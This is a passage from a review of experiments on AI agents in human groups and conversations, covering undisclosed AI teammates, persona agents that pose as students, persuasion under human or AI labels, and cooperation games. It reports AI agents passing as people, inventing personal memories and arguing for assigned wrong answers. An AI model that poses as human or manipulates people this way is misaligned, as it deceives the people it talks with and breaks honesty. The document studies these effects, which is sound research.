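A supportive AI helps by a similar amount in all three tasks. One contrarian AI lowers discussion quality almost only in the film plot task. But in the survival task, people who had worked with a contrarian improved their own rankings by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups.

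The experiment did not include a human following the same script, so it can't show whether a dismissive person would have done as much harm as a dismissive AI.

### Does it matter who guessed correctly?

Yan and colleagues then tested whether the personas' effects depended on participants recognising the AI. They scored each participant's detection ability as the share of AI teammates identified as AI, plus the share of human teammates identified as human, minus one. A score of zero is meant to represent guessing.

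Adding this score to the model changed the estimates very little. In the film-plot task, the effect of one contrarian went from −0.671 to −0.670 on safety and from −0.856 to −0.853 on quality. The supportive AI's effect on quality went from 0.590 to 0.587. The effect of two contrarians on safety changed more, from −0.881 to −0.814, and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Yan and colleagues conclude that AI teammates influence people whether or not people notice them, and call this a "social blindspot".

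The adjustment can't support the second half of that conclusion. Participants' guesses had so little to do with the truth that a high detection score was mostly luck, and adjusting for luck barely changes an estimate. The results would have looked the same even if actually knowing who the AI was would have greatly changed how people reacted.

The score also means different things in different groups. Yan and colleagues add small constants to each share to avoid dividing by zero, so a perfect judge scores 0.50 with one human and one AI teammate but only 0.33 with two humans or two AIs. In an all-human group, participants can score high just by calling both teammates human, and those who enjoyed the discussion may have been more willing to do so. That might help explain why participants with higher scores reported somewhat more safety and satisfaction, although neither association remained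 statistically significant after correction.

In a separate test, the personas' effects on discussion quality did not differ detectably between good and bad guessers (p = 0.777), but their effects on safety (p = 0.003) and satisfaction (p < 0.001) did. These tests pool 17 terms, so they don't identify which effects varied. The follow-up comparisons should have shown this, but for satisfaction in the film-plot task they give the same gap between supportive and contrarian groups, 43.08 standard deviations, for both good and bad guessers. A gap that large is impossible, so there must be an error somewhere, and it remains unclear whether good guessers responded differently to the personas.

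### A warning without labels

The students in the experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues knew more, because all of them, including those in human-only threads, were told in the consent information that AI agents might participate. AI posts had the same format and the same kind of invented display names as human posts. The consent information fell short of identity disclosure, since nobody was told that a particular member was an AI, or even that their thread contained one.

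The students discussed Thanksgiving memories over four days in November 2026, for extra credit in a marketing course. They could come and go but had to post at least once. Three threads had no AI, three had "generic" AI agents, and three had "persona" agents with an age, a gender and a writing style based on real Reddit users. In the threads with AI, one of the four agents had a chance to reply after every two human comments.

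| Outcome | No AI | Generic AI | Persona AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who posted but got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other people, per participant | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Participants who posted more than once | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| How alike people's posts were, on average | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Participants who thought someone was an AI | 61% | 66% | 64% |

Fewer participants went unanswered largely because the agents replied to between 67% and 71% of participants. People did not reply to each other more often, and with generic agents they seem to have done so less. Chakraborty and colleagues also report that students who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, and that nobody in the human-only threads got one so quickly. They infer that a prompt AI reply keeps people in the discussion. If so, more students should have posted a second time in the AI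 threads, but the share who did barely changed. Perhaps the students who received quick replies would have stayed anyway.

The similarity score comes from software that represents the meaning of each post as a list of numbers and compares posts in pairs. Lower scores mean more varied posts, so the fall from 0.40 to about 0.30 suggests that people discussed a wider range of ideas when an AI was present, as they did with ArgumentBot. The evidence is weaker here because each condition had only three threads. Even if every human-only thread had scored higher than every generic-AI thread, complete separation in either direction would happen by chance one time in ten. Pooling the two AI conditions would lower this to one in 42.

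An AI can widen a discussion by asking people to say more. For example, when a student wrote about the year the family dog ate the holiday meal, a generic AI agent asked whether enough was left to salvage dinner, and the student continued the story. People replied to 31% of the generic agents' posts, while human posts in the same threads drew about 17 replies from other people per 100 posts. These figures show no sign that people were less willing to reply to the agents, but 68% of the agents' posts contained questions, which gave them an advantage.

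The persona agents wrote in the first person in 94% of their posts and often shared personal experiences. An AI label would make it obvious that these experiences were invented, so results for the persona agents are a particularly poor guide to how a labelled AI would do.

### Suspicion in all-human threads

In threads with no AI, 61% of students thought a participant was an AI. The share was only three to five points higher in threads that did include one, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 70 questionnaires per condition.

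The 61% isn't directly comparable to the 27.6% in Yan's experiment, because Yan and colleagues asked about each teammate, while Chakraborty and colleagues asked whether anyone in the thread was an AI. In a thread with 24 other people, a student with an independent 4% chance of suspecting each of them would suspect at least one about 62% of the time. Most students in a large group can therefore suspect that someone is an AI even if each member is rarely suspected.

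The warning probably contributed too, since a student could answer yes just because the consent form had mentioned AI. Every condition included the warning, so the experiment can't measure its effect.

Knowing that AI was available may have had a similar effect in an experiment on AI writing tools. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) had 680 Americans hold text discussions in groups of five. All members were human, but some groups had an AI tool to help them write, such as a chat assistant or a menu of suggested replies. Participants suspected 13.8% of the others of using AI in groups without a tool, and between 37.7% and 43.6% in groups with one. Some of the added suspicion may have been correct, because people were using the tools and participants described the resulting text as robotic or generic. But participants who had a tool on their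 own screen also had good reason to think the others had it.

### Adopting wording from a suspected AI

Chen and colleagues went beyond detection and measured whether people were willing to adopt wording from partners they thought were AIs. This is a form of uptake, but the game gave people much less to talk about than a normal discussion would.

Each session had 24 players, some human and the rest AI agents, and ran for 40 rounds. In every round, the software paired the players at random and showed them the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces. Each player described it in one English sentence without seeing their partner's. The two then saw each other's sentences and a score for how similar they were in meaning, which determined their pay. Because partners changed, a group could settle on a common description without anyone addressing the whole group.

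The researchers told players that any partner could be a human or an AI, and that the session might contain no AIs. They ran sessions with 0, 3, 8, 12 and 18 AIs (0%, 12.5%, 33.3%, 50% and 75% of participants).

Final agreement, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, was 0.695 without AIs and about 0.75 with three. It fell to 0.53 with eight and 0.59 with twelve, then recovered to 0.725 with eighteen. Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to competition between two ways of describing the figure. When there were few AIs, they adapted to the humans, who saw something like a sitting rabbit. When AIs were the majority, the humans adapted to them, and the shared description became a list of triangles and squares. With numbers in between, neither group fully adapted to the other.

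There was only one group at each share, so the pattern could partly reflect the particular people in each group. The type of AI also matters. Another group with eight AIs, which ran on a weaker model, reached 0.725.

After the game, each player reviewed nine rounds from the beginning, middle and end. For each round, they saw both sentences, said whether they thought the partner was a human or an AI, or that they weren't sure, and rated their willingness to adopt the partner's sentence on a five-point scale. Willingness was 0.463 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.254 to 0.671) for partners they judged to be AIs, controlling for the AI share, the sentence's length, its similarity to the player's own and its closeness to what the group was saying. Willingness was 0.229 points higher for each standard deviation closer a sentence was to the group's average, so the difference for suspected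 AIs was about as large as that for a sentence two standard deviations further away.

That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats nine ratings from one person as if they came from nine people. Players also rated their willingness in hindsight, and those ratings may differ from what they did during the game.

In the group with 18 AIs, the penalty reversed, and players were more willing to adopt sentences from partners they judged to be AIs (Δ = +0.884, p = 0.010). They also agreed less with the group's final description than players in the group with three AIs did. Chen and colleagues conclude that resistance to AI weakens with exposure and that people conform to what has become the norm without endorsing it.

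The group included only six humans, which is a small sample for that conclusion. They gave at most 54 ratings, and if the pairing was random, only about 12 of those would have been of another human.

The game's payments suggest a simpler explanation. Players earned more by matching their next partner, so they had reason to prefer whichever wording most of the group was using. A description that sounded like a machine was unlikely to match when there were few AIs, but was the most likely to match when there were 18, whatever a player thought of AI. The regression partly accounts for this by including closeness to the group's average, but a numerical similarity score may miss distinctions that players noticed, such as whether a sentence described a rabbit or a set of shapes.

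### When dislike leads to suspicion

The −0.463 compares people's judgements, which researchers did not assign at random. A player may have rejected a sentence because it seemed to come from an AI, or may have found it odd and unhelpful and therefore both rejected it and called its writer an AI. Players were asked both questions together, after the game, so there is no way to tell which judgement came first. Players were also asked whether a focus on geometry or a disruption of the group's convergence had made them suspect an AI. Both are reasons not to adopt a sentence as well, but Chen and colleagues did not analyse the answers.

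Random pairing makes a partner's true identity random, but the AIs also wrote different sentences from the humans. Comparing partners by true identity would therefore mix the effect of who wrote a message with the effect of what it said.

Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz (2023), in *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse*, found that both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to attribute tweets to bots when the tweets contradicted their own politics. They found the same pattern with real tweets from Russian government bots and comparable tweets from humans. *Not our kind of crowd!*, which draws on two datasets about the US electorate, likewise reports that partisanship distorts people's ability to identify bots and their intentions to interact with them.

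In a further experiment, Schweitzer and colleagues showed that influence can also run in the other direction, with the attribution of posts to bots changing how people perceive online political discussion. Disliking what someone says could lead people to suspect a bot, and the suspicion could then make them take the discussion less seriously. A correlation such as Chen's does not separate these two effects.

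People don't always suspect that a participant they dislike is an AI, though. The contrarian AIs in Yan's experiment gave participants many reasons to dislike them, but the study found no significant difference in how often participants identified contrarian and supportive AIs. Perhaps rudeness seems human, especially to people who expect chatbots to be polite. Different things may also raise suspicion in different settings, such as a political opponent's view on Twitter, stiff prose on Reddit, or a list of triangles in a game about a rabbit.

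This may be why believing that a participant is an AI is associated with opposite outcomes in different studies. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people who thought they had faced an AI were more persuaded, while Chen's players were less willing to adopt a sentence they attributed to one. Both results could arise without the belief having any effect if debaters guessed "AI" when arguments were polished and players guessed it when descriptions were strange.

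### What disclosure would have done

Measuring the effect of disclosing an AI requires comparing groups that are told who is an AI with similar groups that have the same AI but are not told. None of the three experiments included a group that was told. Nor did the persuasion experiment on Reddit, where users did not know that some accounts were AIs.

Participants who correctly guess that a member is an AI are a poor substitute for a group that was told. They may differ from other participants in ways that also affect their reactions, such as how much they use chatbots or how closely they read. Their suspicion is also private. When a name tag identifies the AI, all members know, and know that the others know, so they can joke about the AI, agree to ignore it or ask it to stop. A participant who only suspects that another member is an AI risks insulting a person by saying so.

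Disclosing which members were AIs would also have made some of their behaviour implausible, such as a teammate saying "just me here" or a persona agent reminiscing about Thanksgiving. An experimenter would have to either keep the script and add an AI label, which would isolate the label's effect but make the AI seem strange, or write a new script that suits an openly artificial member.

Yan and colleagues state that disclosure alone is not enough, because the personas would still affect people who knew they were AI. Chen and colleagues argue that people tend to protect themselves by resisting an AI agent and that hiding its identity suppresses this tendency, which implies that disclosure would reduce its influence. Both predictions are reasonable, but neither experiment tested them because neither included a group that was told which members were AI.

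The effect of disclosure may differ even between the two personas. A curt "whatever" could hurt less if members know it comes from an AI, because no person is dismissing them, so the contrarian persona might reduce psychological safety less. Praise could also count for less coming from a known AI, which might shrink the supportive persona's gain in discussion quality. If so, disclosure would help groups with a contrarian AI and harm groups with a supportive one, and an experiment that averaged the two could find no effect.

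## One-to-one conversations in which the stated identity is randomised

In one-to-one experiments, researchers can keep the partner's behaviour the same and randomly vary whether they describe the partner as a human or an AI. These experiments isolate the effect of the label well, but they don't include the other listeners in a group discussion, and the simplest don't involve a conversation at all.

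### Labels on a written message

Gallegos and colleagues showed each of 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as drug importation or letting colleges pay student athletes. They chose little-discussed issues so that people would be open to persuasion, and corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. The message came with one of three descriptions: information from an "expert AI model", information from a "policy expert", or just "information". Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

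The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. The shift was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label (95% interval −2.89 to 0.80), and 0.11 points larger than with no label (−1.73 to 1.96). Neither difference is statistically significant.

The AI label could still reduce a message's effect enough to matter. The largest reduction within the interval for the comparison with a human label is 2.89 points, or about 30% of a message's average effect. For the comparison with no label, it is 1.73 points, or about 18%.

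Gallegos and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of 3 points, which makes 3 a natural limit for an equivalence test. Their figures imply a 90% interval of about −2.6 to 0.5 for the human comparison and −1.4 to 1.7 for the no-label comparison, so both would pass the test. With a limit of 2 points, only the no-label comparison would pass. The no-label comparison is the one that matters for a labelling law, and it provides fairly good evidence that the label does little.

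Dividing the no-label interval by 0.64, the increase in the share of readers who believed an AI wrote the message, gives an estimated effect of that belief between a loss of 2.7 points and a gain of 3.1. So even readers who had never suspected an AI would probably not react very strongly to finding out, at least with messages like these.

When the analysis excludes people who disbelieved their label, the AI label's disadvantage against the human label grows from 1.04 to 1.82 points (−3.74 to 0.10, p = 0.063). Some growth is expected because disbelievers dilute the effect, but removing that dilution would only bring the gap to about 1.24. The rest could be chance, or it could come from who was excluded. The analysis dropped 57 people from the human-label group and 29 from the AI-label group. If readers who found a message weak were quicker to doubt that a human expert wrote it, excluding them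 would make the human label look more persuasive than it was.

Older participants reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, by an estimated 3.13 points (0.46 to 5.80), even though the abstract lists age among the characteristics across which the results held. Age was one of five characteristics tested, and the difference is only just significant after correction (p = 0.044), so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

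Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and used factual, logical messages, which may persuade people regardless of who wrote them. They suggest that an AI label could reduce persuasion more if the AI relied on personal appeals. For example, a label could weaken an appeal such as "as a mother, I worry about this" more than it would weaken an argument that cites a budget figure.

### The same chatbot as an AI or an expert

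In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin and colleagues asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief over two rounds of conversation. The researchers introduced it to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert", and also varied whether it wrote in a neutral or a human-like style. The final sample was 955 people, of whom 506 described a conspiracy theory and 449 described another belief.

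Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. The label made no significant difference, nor did the writing style or any combination of the two (all p-values above 0.25).

The paper also reports a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of a model without the label or the style. A *Bayes factor* measures how much better one model predicts the data than another. The larger model has six extra terms (the label, the style and their interactions), so this figure combines the evidence against all six. If each contributed equally, the evidence against any one of them would be about 9 to 1, which is decent support for a small or absent label effect.

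The paper's text gives no confidence interval for the label's effect, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. In the same regression, the interval for the type of belief extends 2.4 points either side of the estimate. The label split the sample about as evenly, so its interval should be about as wide. The label's p-value is above 0.25, so its estimated effect is within about 1.4 points of zero. The true effect could therefore be as large as 3.8 points in either direction, which is half the average fall in confidence.

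Not everyone given the "expert" label believed they were talking to a human, and the word doesn't strictly mean one. In open-ended comments, 45% of the people in that group described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. More people also dropped out under the expert label (47.5% against 42.7%), but the result held when Boissin and colleagues assumed that everyone who left had not changed their mind. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the result does not mean the source never matters, and that her team plans to test an AI that people have reason to distrust.

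Ballot and colleagues used much the same method and found that the label mattered a lot. People in the US and UK with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine debated a COVID conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds. Their confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and by 12.9 with a human label, a gap of 5.88 points (2.58 to 9.17). In a control group that chatted with the AI about the fire department, confidence rose by 0.8. The researchers had predicted that the AI label would lower confidence more, because people might feel less judged by a machine.

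Excluding the 87 people who doubted the human label, almost a third of those who saw it, probably exaggerated the gap. Putting them back would shrink it to about 4 points if they had moved as far as people who knew they were talking to an AI, and to 1.7 points if they had not moved at all. The penalty is probably real but smaller than the reported figure.

Participants also rated the AI-labelled partner as less neutral, and this difference statistically accounts for 3.86 of the 5.88 points. They gave those ratings after the debate, though, and those who had changed their minds may have judged the partner to be fair because of that.

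Ballot and colleagues explain the disagreement with the earlier experiment by topic and timing. Health matters more to people than most conspiracy theories do, and attitudes to chatbots may have worsened. The disagreement is also smaller than it seems. About a third of the people in the "expert" group whose comments were clear enough to classify suspected an AI, so that label changed the beliefs of perhaps two-thirds. A belief effect of 5.5 points would then produce a label effect of about 3.8, at the limit of what the earlier data allow. Correcting for exclusions makes the gap smaller, which leaves the two results reasonably compatible.

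The style of the messages may have added to the penalty. To keep the wording comparable, Ballot and colleagues had a second AI rewrite every reply under both labels in a human-like tone, which made the replies blunter. People may resent bluntness from a chatbot that they would accept from a journalist. Boissin's team found no interaction between style and label, which counts against this explanation.

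### Arguing back

Other experiments found the opposite of an AI penalty. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more open to its view than those who thought they were talking to a person.

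In their messages to a supposed AI, people disagreed openly less often, used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. These are all signs of less *counterarguing*, which means coming up with reasons against what a partner says, aloud or in thought.

Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind, so they like arguing with a partner who might give way. They think of an AI as fixed, so arguing with it seems a waste of effort and they listen instead. On this account, arguing makes a person's view harder to shift, because each reply means finding another reason for it. For example, someone who prefers to exercise in the morning might answer a partner's case for evenings with "Yes, but it's easier to get motivated in the morning."

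Salvi and colleagues saw something similar in their debates, where participants argued for an assigned side. People tended to become more attached to that side in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent.

Tomaino and Jung tested the explanation by varying the conditions it depends on. Participants argued with the AI more, and its advantage shrank, when they were told it could be persuaded or were given the explicit goal of persuading their partner. The AI lost its relative advantage when participants received a one-way message and could not reply.

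This is better evidence for a mechanism than a correlation between arguing and persuasion would be, because the researchers manipulated the supposed causes. But each result has another possible explanation. An AI that can change its mind may sound less sure of its facts. A goal of persuading someone might make people resist any partner. A one-way message also removes replies tailored to the reader. The arguing account is attractive because it explains all three results.

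A rival explanation is that people regard AI as impartial. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala and Lu found that people were more receptive to messages they disagreed with when they thought an AI had written them, because they saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading. If that were the main reason for the advantage, the advantage should also appear with one-way messages, but Tomaino and Jung found none there, and Gallegos and colleagues also found none. Being receptive to a message is also a weaker outcome than changing one's mind.

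Tomaino's account gives the direction of these results but not their size, so it isn't clear whether the AI label was worth 1 point or 10. Set beside the other experiments, the pattern is untidy:

| Experiment | AI label compared with | Could people reply? | Persuasion with the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | No label | No | No clear difference |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy expert | No | No clear difference |
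| Boissin and colleagues | Expert | Yes | No clear difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | Yes | Lower |
| Tomaino | Person | Yes | Higher |
| Tomaino | Person | No | Advantage gone |

The written-message results fit Tomaino's account, but the debunking conversations don't. Participants in those conversations could reply, and the AI label still gave no advantage. The account might still be consistent with the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, because an "expert" can seem as unlikely as an AI to change its mind, in which case people would argue equally little with both. Their analysis of what participants wrote fits that explanation. Participants used a narrower vocabulary with the AI label, but there was no significant difference in their use of words that connect arguments.

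The result from Ballot and colleagues is harder to explain this way. People might hope to persuade a communication student or a journalist, so they should have argued more under those labels. But participants reported slightly more counterarguing with the AI label, if anything (d = 0.20, p = 0.06). They were reporting private thoughts, such as looking for flaws in the responses, whereas Tomaino and Jung looked at what people typed. People may well stop answering a chatbot but continue to disagree with it silently. The mechanism depends on whether silent objections harden a view as much as typed ones do, which is still unknown.

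Careful studies have found effects in both directions, most likely because an AI label makes people less inclined to argue, which helps the AI, but also makes some of them trust it less, which hurts it. On a question like when to exercise, distrust hardly matters, so the label helps overall. Among vaccine sceptics discussing COVID, distrust could easily outweigh the benefit of less argument. This explanation is a guess, because none of these experiments separated the two effects.

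If Tomaino is right even some of the time, disclosure could make an AI more persuasive, because people would resist a chatbot less when it is honestly labelled than when it passes as a person. That would weaken the case for labels as a defence against manipulation.

### Arguing in front of other people

Tomaino's participants had no audience, so applying the mechanism to a group is an inference. It seems likely to weaken there, because a rebuttal also addresses the other members. Suppose five neighbours are discussing a new cycle lane and a labelled AI argues for it. A neighbour who opposes the lane may think the AI will never change its mind but answer it anyway to persuade two others who are undecided. Having a goal of persuading someone is one of the conditions under which the AI's advantage shrank.

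In the video calls that Johnson and colleagues studied, the voice agent Lisa faced less scrutiny in private rooms than in the shared call. This is only weak evidence that an audience increases scrutiny, because the rooms also differed in other ways.

People could also argue with the AI less in a group than they would one-to-one. Those who enjoy arguing with someone persuadable would have four better choices than the AI, and may spend the whole discussion arguing with each other. Nobody would then answer the AI's point, and others in the group might take that as agreement.

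Even when someone does answer the AI, the rest of the group may not benefit, because thinking up a rebuttal strengthens the view of the person who does it, and the others only hear the result. A good rebuttal might still persuade them by giving them a good reason, but Tomaino's account doesn't cover that effect. In a group of five, most people are listening most of the time, so differences in how much they argue may matter less than in a private chat.

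Testing this would require randomising both the label and whether another human is present, then counting each person's objections to the AI.

### Talking to a person labelled as a bot

The partners in the studies above were all AIs. *Human or Not?* (Huang-Isherwood, Cho and colleagues, 2025) used human partners instead. Its 126 participants exchanged messages for 30 minutes with trained members of the research team, and the researchers led some of them to believe they were messaging a bot. Half of the design used political topics and half used casual ones.

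People who thought they were chatting with a human reported a more positive relationship with their partner and more interest in politics. This complements the debunking studies because here the AI label had a negative effect even though it was false. Labels therefore can't matter only because they draw attention to flaws in what a machine writes.

With about 63 people per label, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. Significant results from samples this small tend to overstate the true effect. Using a live partner also makes the label's direct effect hard to isolate. If people write less to a supposed bot, the human at the other end has less to respond to and becomes less interesting to talk to. The measured difference then includes both the label's direct effect and everything that follows from it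 over half an hour. Including these later effects is realistic for predicting what would happen in a real conversation.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, avoided the problem by preparing every reply in advance. Their participants, German university students aged 18 to 35, spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions, a procedure that psychologists use to make strangers feel close. The answers they received had been written either by people in a laboratory or by Google's PaLM 2 in the role of fictional students. The researchers varied the label independently of the true source, so some human answers were labelled as AI and some AI answers as human. They analysed data from 334 people in this part of the study.

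Labelling a partner as an AI made people feel less close to it and write shorter answers, though they still felt some closeness. When labelled as human, the AI's answers made people feel closer than real people's answers did, apparently because the AI disclosed more about itself.

Some of the penalty may arise because what the partners said did not fit the AI label. Every partner gave a name, an age, a home town and a subject of study. These details are ordinary for a fellow student but obviously made up when they come from an AI, which gives people little reason to confide in return. An AI that spoke openly as an AI might face a smaller penalty.

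People who say less to an AI develop less closeness in a friendship exercise and, if Tomaino is right, get less practice defending their view in a disagreement. But people who type less will also use "but" and "however" less, whatever they think of their partner's persuadability, so Tomaino's counts of these words are convincing only if they allow for the length of the replies. People argued more once they thought the AI could be persuaded, which suggests something more specific than low effort, although a persuadable AI may simply be more interesting to talk to.

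### Disclosing more to "Sam"

An experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues suggests that a label can affect how people respond even when nobody believes it. Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that 22 adults each talked to two chatbots that followed the same script. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named "Sam". Both asked about health, work, social life and personal goals.

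Participants wrote more to Sam than to D12, found the conversation with Sam more comforting, and credited Sam with more capacity to feel and act, even though most of them suspected that both were chatbots. However, they rated D12 as slightly friendlier and used more emotional language with it, and they did not trust either one significantly more.

If most participants disbelieved the label, changes in how many people thought their partner was an AI can't explain much of the label's effect. People may respond to the difference between a person's name, like "Sam", and an impersonal one, like "Chatbot D12", whatever they believe about the partner. The same could apply in a group chat, where the name tag "Alex (AI Participant)" might draw more conversation than "AI Participant 4" because it keeps a friendly name.

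The sample is tiny, and each person met both versions and could compare them. Participants who noticed that only the introduction had changed could have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered accordingly. The result is best treated as a reason to test names separately from labels.

### What people guess when nobody tells them

In two further studies, researchers asked participants to guess what they had been talking to. The results point in opposite directions, though guesses are weak evidence of cause.

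In debates run by Salvi and colleagues, people who thought their opponent was an AI were more persuaded. The 95% interval for the increase in odds runs from 3% to 83%, so the association could be trivial or large. People recognised GPT-4 in about three out of four debates against it, but did no better than chance when the opponent was human. Salvi and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that people find it easier to concede when no human sees them lose.

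Neither Tomaino's account nor the face-saving one fully fits the other evidence. Salvi's debaters all had a side to argue for, and in Tomaino and Jung's experiments, having a goal of persuading the partner reduced the AI's advantage. Ballot and colleagues measured threats to people's self-image directly and found that the AI label slightly increased them (d = 0.24).

A later correction to the paper does not change the result about guesses. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent was not significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without it (p = 0.07, corrected from 0.04).

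*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a difference in the other direction. In its fourth experiment, people answered questions about physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with "an advisor" that was either GPT-5 or another participant. The advisor argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

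Among people advised by GPT-5, eight of the nine who thought it was human (89%) were persuaded on the last question, against 69% of those who recognised it as an AI. With so few people in the first group, the difference is far from significant (p = 0.243). The comparison among people with human advisers is more informative because their guesses split almost evenly, with 53% saying "AI". The persuasion rates for the two guesses were 51% and 47%. But with about 60 people on each side, even this comparison could have missed a true difference of 15 points or more.

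Differences in which participants guessed wrong may explain the apparent conflict. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as a human adviser's and arrived faster than most people could type. Anyone who missed those clues was probably not paying close attention, and inattentive people may also accept advice more readily. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy thinking hard were the best at resisting persuasion. In Salvi's debates, GPT-4 wrote only a sentence or two at a time, so whether people guessed it was an AI may have depended more on how good its arguments were.

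Across all the questions, people agreed with GPT-5 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers, even though 94% of the people it advised knew afterwards that it was an AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were also more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, across 18,978 conversations. With that kind of advantage, an AI that lost a few percentage points of agreement because of a label would still be more persuasive than most of the people in the discussion.

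## Cooperation games with partners labelled human or AI

In a cooperation game, people risk money on what a partner will do, so their choices are more convincing evidence of trust than a statement that they trust a chatbot. Researchers can also script the partner's moves, so that players face identical behaviour whether the partner is labelled human or AI.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose A (*cooperation*) or B (*defection*) without knowing the other's choice. In one version, each player gets 70 points if both choose A and 40 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the player who chose B gets 80 and the other gets 10. A player always scores more by choosing B, whatever the partner does (80 instead of 70, or 40 instead of 10), but if both choose B, each gets 40 instead of the 70 they would have got by both choosing A.

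The *public goods game* creates the same conflict in a group. Suppose four players have 100 tokens each and decide how many to put in a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally among the four. If all four put in everything, each ends up with 150 tokens. A player who keeps all 100 while the others put in everything ends up with 212.5.

### The penalty for a known machine

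*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 698 people each played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a single partner, either another person or a learning algorithm. The researchers told roughly half the players the truth about whether their partner was human and told the rest the opposite.

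People cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans. They cooperated less with either kind of partner if they had been told it was a bot. For bots, the drop was about ten percentage points, enough to cancel their advantage over humans. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between transparency and efficiency, where efficiency means how much cooperation a bot can get from people. They add that society would have to decide in advance whether to let bots pass as human, because asking people for permission would reveal that their partner is a bot.

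In another condition, 190 players paired with a bot were told that it was a bot and that people do better when they treat it like a human. They cooperated no more than players who were told only that it was a bot.

The ten points reflect both people's reaction to the label and the algorithm's adaptation to its partner. When players defected more against a known bot, the algorithm lowered its target payoff and became less likely to work towards mutual cooperation. Early defection could therefore lead to more defection later.

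In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) removed this feedback. Across two experiments, 4,171 Americans played ten rounds with a partner described as either a bot or a human. The partner was always a program that cooperated every time, defected every time, chose at random or copied the player's previous move ("tit for tat"). In the first experiment, the bot label cut the odds of cooperation by 65%. A player with a 70% chance of cooperating with a supposed human would have about a 45% chance of cooperating with a supposed bot.

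The penalty varies between countries. Deroy and colleagues (2025) found that Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans in two games, while people in Japan cooperated equally with both. The penalty doesn't appear in every Western sample either. According to *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, a prisoner's dilemma study with 402 players, *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025), found no significant difference between human and AI partners.

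### Distrust or exploitation

People may defect against an AI partner because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and don't mind taking advantage of it. Evidence that the AI cooperates should reduce defection in the first case but could increase it in the second.

PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that, across five games, people trusted and cooperated less when they knew that ChatGPT was choosing the other player's moves, because they expected it to be selfish. In fact, it tended to choose generously. When players were unsure whether they faced an AI, they behaved normally.

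*Algorithm exploitation* (2021) reports nine experiments that suggest people exploit AI partners. Participants did not mistrust the AI, but they cooperated with it less than with people. Harrell and Traeger's results are consistent with this, since cooperation with an always-cooperating partner fell over time when players thought it was a bot, compared with when they thought it was human. Feelings about exploitation may explain the difference between countries. Deroy and colleagues found that people in Japan felt much the same about exploiting a cooperative AI as about exploiting a cooperative human, while Americans did not.

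Both motives probably influence players, with their relative strength depending on what players know about the AI. However, neither kind of game includes much conversation, and people have more reason to cooperate with a partner that can make promises.

### AI agents that talk and act fairly

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given above. Students had a new partner in each round, and the two players each sent two messages before choosing.

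The AI partners were GPT-4 agents with one of three personas. The selfish agent considered only its own points, the cooperative agent tried to maximise both players' points, and the fair agent considered both players but slightly favoured itself. In the labelled setting, students knew whether they were playing "humans" or "intelligent machines". In the unlabelled setting, they knew only that a partner might be either.

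*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), the study's preprint, gives the figures for both settings. The first two columns show how many percentage points lower cooperation was than in human pairs. The last two show how often students defected after agreeing to cooperate.

| Partner | Shortfall, labelled | Shortfall, unlabelled | Promises broken, labelled | Promises broken, unlabelled |
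|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | – | 45.2% | 54.5% |
| Fair AI | 3.8 | 2.2 | 56.8% | 63.0% |
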